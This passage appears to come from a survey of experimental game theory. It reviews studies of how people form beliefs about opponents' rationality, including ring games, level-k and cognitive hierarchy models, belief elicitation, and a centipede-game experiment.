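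Row subjects chose up more often when their beliefs made it more attractive, but for some beliefs they usually chose the option worth fewer points on average. Suppose X is 80 and Row thinks Column will choose left with probability 0.3. Up is then worth 24 points on average and down 14, but up has a 70% chance of paying nothing. Row subjects usually chose wrongly only when, as here, the option worth more on average was also more likely to pay nothing. Friedman and Ward explain this by saying that extra points matter less to people who already have many. If the value of points grew with their square root, for example, down would be better here. Row would then be rational to choose it, and the experimenter would have misjudged Row's payoffs.

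Column subjects made a different mistake. They expected Row to choose up overwhelmingly when X was large and down overwhelmingly when X was small. In equilibrium, Row chooses up half the time whatever X is, and Row subjects stayed fairly close to that. Friedman and Ward suggest that Column subjects expected Row to reason no further than finding his best choice against someone equally likely to choose left or right, which is up when X is large. But Row subjects foresaw that Column would expect up and choose right. On this account, Column is wrong about Row's choice because she is wrong about his beliefs.

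Row subjects also reasoned more deeply in a separate set of games that were the same for everyone. Since Friedman and Ward had assigned the roles at random, they concluded that playing as Row had made people think harder about their opponents. They also calculated what subjects would have chosen if they had always played the best reply to their stated beliefs, and if their beliefs had been right but their choices still noisy. Neither calculation reproduced the actual choices. Errors in choices mattered more for Row, while errors in beliefs mattered more for Column.

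All of this assumes that asking people for their beliefs doesn't change how they play. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects on later choices, and Schotter and Trevino (2014), in a review of such methods, judged that asking is not too intrusive. But asking did change play in repeated matching pennies with unequal payoffs. Questions about higher-order beliefs may be more intrusive, since a player asked what her opponent thinks she believes may never have considered it before.

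### Counting levels of belief in rationality

Looking only at choices avoids that problem, but in most games choices reveal little about players' levels of belief in rationality. In a game from *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020), two players each name a whole number, say from 1 to 10. A player gets a payoff of 1 if his number is exactly one below the other's, or if both name 1. Naming 10 never wins, so a rational player names at most 9. If he also believes the other is rational, he names at most 8, and each further level lowers the limit by one. Someone who names 4 may hold five levels of belief in rationality, or he may just have a hunch that the other will name 5.

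Kneeland's *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality* (2015) solved this with *ring games*. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends only on his own choice and one neighbour's. One player has a dominant choice. Each subject plays all four positions in two such games, which differ only in that player's payoffs.

The payoffs below come from a later ring experiment, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*. Player 1's dominant choice is a in the first game and d in the second. Player 2's payoffs are the same in both games:

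| If player 1 chooses | player 2 gets from a | from b | from c | from d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 8 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| **b** | 14 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| **c** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| **d** | 18 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

If player 2 believes that player 1 is rational, he chooses b in the first game and a in the second. If he ignores player 1's payoffs, the two games look identical to him, so he has no reason to change his choice. Player 3's payoff depends on player 2's choice, so to change his choice correctly, player 3 must also believe that player 2 believes player 1 is rational. Player 4 must in turn believe that player 3 believes this.

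Kneeland assumed that people don't respond to payoffs further away than their belief in rationality reaches. If so, a subject who switches correctly as player 2 but makes the same choice in both games as player 3 reveals his exact level of reasoning, whereas the number-naming game gives only a maximum.

In her data, 93% of subjects were rational, 71% were rational and believed that others were, 44% held at least two levels of belief in rationality, and 22% held at least three. So 22% were rational but did not believe that others were, 27% stopped after one level of belief, and another 22% stopped after two. Common belief in rationality requires every level, so at most 22% of these subjects could have met it.

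### Limited ability or doubt about others

A subject who stops after one level of reasoning may be unable to go further, or may be able to but doubt that other people are that rational. Friedenberg and Kneeland looked for subjects of the second kind by dropping the assumption that people ignore distant payoffs.

Suppose player 2 believes that player 1 is rational with probability 4/5, and that with probability 1/5 he makes whichever choice could pay him 6, his lucky number. That choice is c in the first game and a in the second. Player 2's best reply is then d in the first game, worth 15.2, and a in the second, worth 16. Player 2 doesn't follow the pattern that belief in rationality requires, but he does change his choice when player 1's payoffs change. He has therefore thought about how player 1 decides, and he departs from the pattern because he doubts that player 1 is rational.

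Friedenberg and Kneeland could classify 267 of their 295 subjects. Even on the most generous reading of their choices, 49% showed no belief in others' rationality and 32% showed only one level. Yet half the subjects responded to payoffs at the greatest distance in the ring. 60% responded to payoffs further away than their belief in rationality reached, so limited ability to think about other people's thinking can't explain why that belief went no further. Random errors don't explain it either. In a second version of the games, the experimenters rearranged only player 1's payoffs, which left every step of the deletion procedure unchanged. Random errors should have produced the same pattern of choices in both versions, but the patterns differed.

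The doubters were often right. Among subjects who responded at the greatest distance, those whose choices fitted belief in rationality at every level the game could test would have earned 13.31 on average against the choices people actually made, compared with 14.61 for the others.

Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, tried to remove subjects' uncertainty about their opponents. Their 293 subjects played ring games and two-player guessing games, once against computers and once against choices that other students had made earlier. The instructions explained that the computers try to earn as much as possible, believe that everyone else does too, and believe that everyone believes this about the computers. In the guessing games, 30% of subjects reached the highest level of reasoning against computers, compared with 16% against students' choices.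 Subjects' levels in the two kinds of game were related when they faced computers, but not detectably when they faced students' choices. Uncertainty about the opponent therefore accounts for part of what looks like shallow or erratic reasoning.

Ability still matters, because around 70% of subjects stayed below the third level even against computers. The instructions may have taught some people how to reason and confused others, so this figure doesn't measure ability alone. In *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, subjects also played ring games in which players moved in turn, so choosing correctly took one more step of reasoning. More than half of those at the second and third levels couldn't take that extra step.

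That seems to conflict with Friedenberg and Kneeland, who found that nearly three quarters of their subjects at those levels responded to more distant payoffs. But responding to a distant payoff is easier than working out the right response. Someone may realise that player 3 will act differently when player 1's payoffs change, but be unable to work out how.

### Models with mistakes built in

Experimental economists often describe limited reasoning with *level-k models*, which date from the mid-1990s. A level-0 player chooses without strategic reasoning, often at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the number-naming game, a level-1 player who expects 5 from level 0 names 4. A level-2 player then names 3, a level-3 player names 2, and players at higher levels name 1.

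These models violate the correct beliefs assumption. A level-3 player names 2 because he thinks the other player is at level 2 and will name 3. A level-2 player expects his opponent to name 4, so the level-3 player thinks the other player is wrong about both his choice and his beliefs, as Column is in the hierarchy behind a. If two level-3 players meet, each is also wrong about the other.

The *cognitive hierarchy* model of Camerer, Ho and Chong makes the mistake smaller. A player still thinks that everyone else is at a lower level, but he is right about the relative sizes of the groups below him. If 20% of people are at level 0, 40% at level 1 and 40% at level 2, a level-2 player leaves out his own group and thinks that a third of the others are at level 0 and two thirds at level 1.

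Both models seem to compete with common belief in rationality, but Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, derives cognitive hierarchy from it. She treats a player's level as a parameter, like a firm's cost. A level-0 player gets 0 whatever happens, so any choice is rational for him, and everyone else has the game's ordinary payoffs. She then adds three restrictions on beliefs, which all players commonly believe:

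- A player is certain that the other has a lower level than his own.
- He expects a level-0 player to make each choice with equal probability.
- He gives the lower levels their true relative proportions.

With these restrictions, common belief in rationality almost always leads to the choices of the cognitive hierarchy model. A level-1 player can hold only one belief, so his choice is settled after one step. A level-2 player thinks only about levels 0 and 1, so his choice is settled after two. All players in this derivation are able to reason further, but a level-2 player stops because his beliefs about the other player leave him nothing more to work out. Liu points out that we therefore can't tell from his choices whether his belief hierarchy is finite or infinite.

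*Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* gives the classic level-k model a similar foundation, and concludes that experimenters can interpret the levels they estimate as beliefs about opponents. It also shows that much depends on the assumptions about level 0. If the only restriction on players' beliefs is that others have lower levels, and level 0 may do anything, then a player at any level above 0 can make any choice that is rational for some belief. In the number-naming game, even a level-7 player could name 9, because he might believe that the other player is at level 0 and will name 10.

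In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had teammates write to each other about how to play, to learn what people expect of level-0 players. In a beauty contest, where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, these expectations matched what level-0 players did. They didn't match in a variant of the 11–20 game, in which a player asks for an amount of money and earns a bonus for asking slightly less than the opponent. Neither the expectations nor the level-0 players' choices in that game fitted the model's usual assumption about level 0, so a researcher who used that assumption could assign people the wrong levels.

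Estimated levels nevertheless reflect real differences between people. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked subjects for their plans in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and for their beliefs about others' plans. They classified a substantial fraction of subjects as level 1 or level 2, and subjects with more cognitive ability or more experience tended to have higher levels. Because these estimates use stated beliefs as well as plans, they rely less on guesses about what subjects expected.

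### Asking about beliefs about beliefs

Few experiments ask people directly what they think others believe. Manski and Neri (2013), in *First- and second-order subjective expectations in strategic decision-making*, did so in a game of hide-and-seek. They asked participants for first- and second-order beliefs as probabilities and checked whether each person's answers were coherent. Their strong criterion requires a person to give an event the same probability at both levels, while their weak criterion requires only that the person rank events in the same order. Participants varied in how coherent they were. But even a perfectly coherent person can be wrong about what his opponent believes, because coherence concerns only how one person's beliefs fit together.

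Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked for both levels in a short centipede game.

| Who stops the game | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at her first move | 20 | 10 |
| Bob, at his only move | 10 | 40 |
| Ann, at her second move | 40 | 30 |
| Nobody | 25 | 45 |

Ann stops at once under backward induction. She should continue if she thinks Bob will continue with probability at least 1/3, and Bob should continue if he thinks Ann will continue again with probability at least 2/3.

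Sixty students played this game for 15 rounds with changing partners. Another sixty played a version in which the two payoffs always added up to 50, but the same beliefs justified the same choices as in the first game. In each round, Ann predicted whether Bob would continue. Bob then gave a probability for each combination of Ann's plan and prediction, and gave these probabilities again if she continued. His answers covered her choices and beliefs together, as a type's belief does.

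Players chose rationally, given their stated beliefs, about 80% of the time or more, but they were less sure of each other's rationality. Bob counted as believing that Ann was rational if he was certain that she either predicted he would stop and stopped at once, or predicted he would continue and planned to continue once and then stop. He often gave some probability to other cases too. This test is strict, because a Bob who is 95% sure that Ann is rational fails it, although doubts that small may not affect which choices are rationalizable.

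After Ann continued, Bob could still see her move as rational, but only if he was certain that she expected him to continue and would stop at her next turn. Forward induction requires this belief, and participants in Bob's role seldom held it.

Bobs became more confident of Ann's rationality over the rounds in the version with a fixed total payoff, but not in the ordinary version. Wang attributes the difference to some people wanting to increase the total, which grows as the ordinary game continues. Consistent with this, Anns in the ordinary version continued more often and more often expected Bob to continue. If Wang is right, part of what looks like doubt about Ann's rationality is uncertainty about how much she cares about the total.

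Wang's main results concern how confident Bob is that Ann is rational, not how often he is right about her prediction. Measuring correctness would require comparing each Bob's answer with his own partner's prediction, but a single round couldn't show whether he was right, because he states probabilities and she makes one prediction. One would have to check over many rounds whether, when Bobs gave a prediction a 70% probability, their partners made it about 70% of the time.

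Experience probably affects whether people are right about each other's beliefs. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) studies games with private information, in which "cursed" players underestimate how much others' choices depend on what they privately know. This happens in the first rounds of many laboratory games, before players have had a chance to learn how others play. Equilibrium versions of the theory assume that players are nonetheless right about how often others make each choice. *Cursed Rationalizability* drops that assumption and still predicts the typical errors, provided players are also assumed to be cautious. The errors are therefore not evidence that inexperienced players have correct beliefs about how others will choose.
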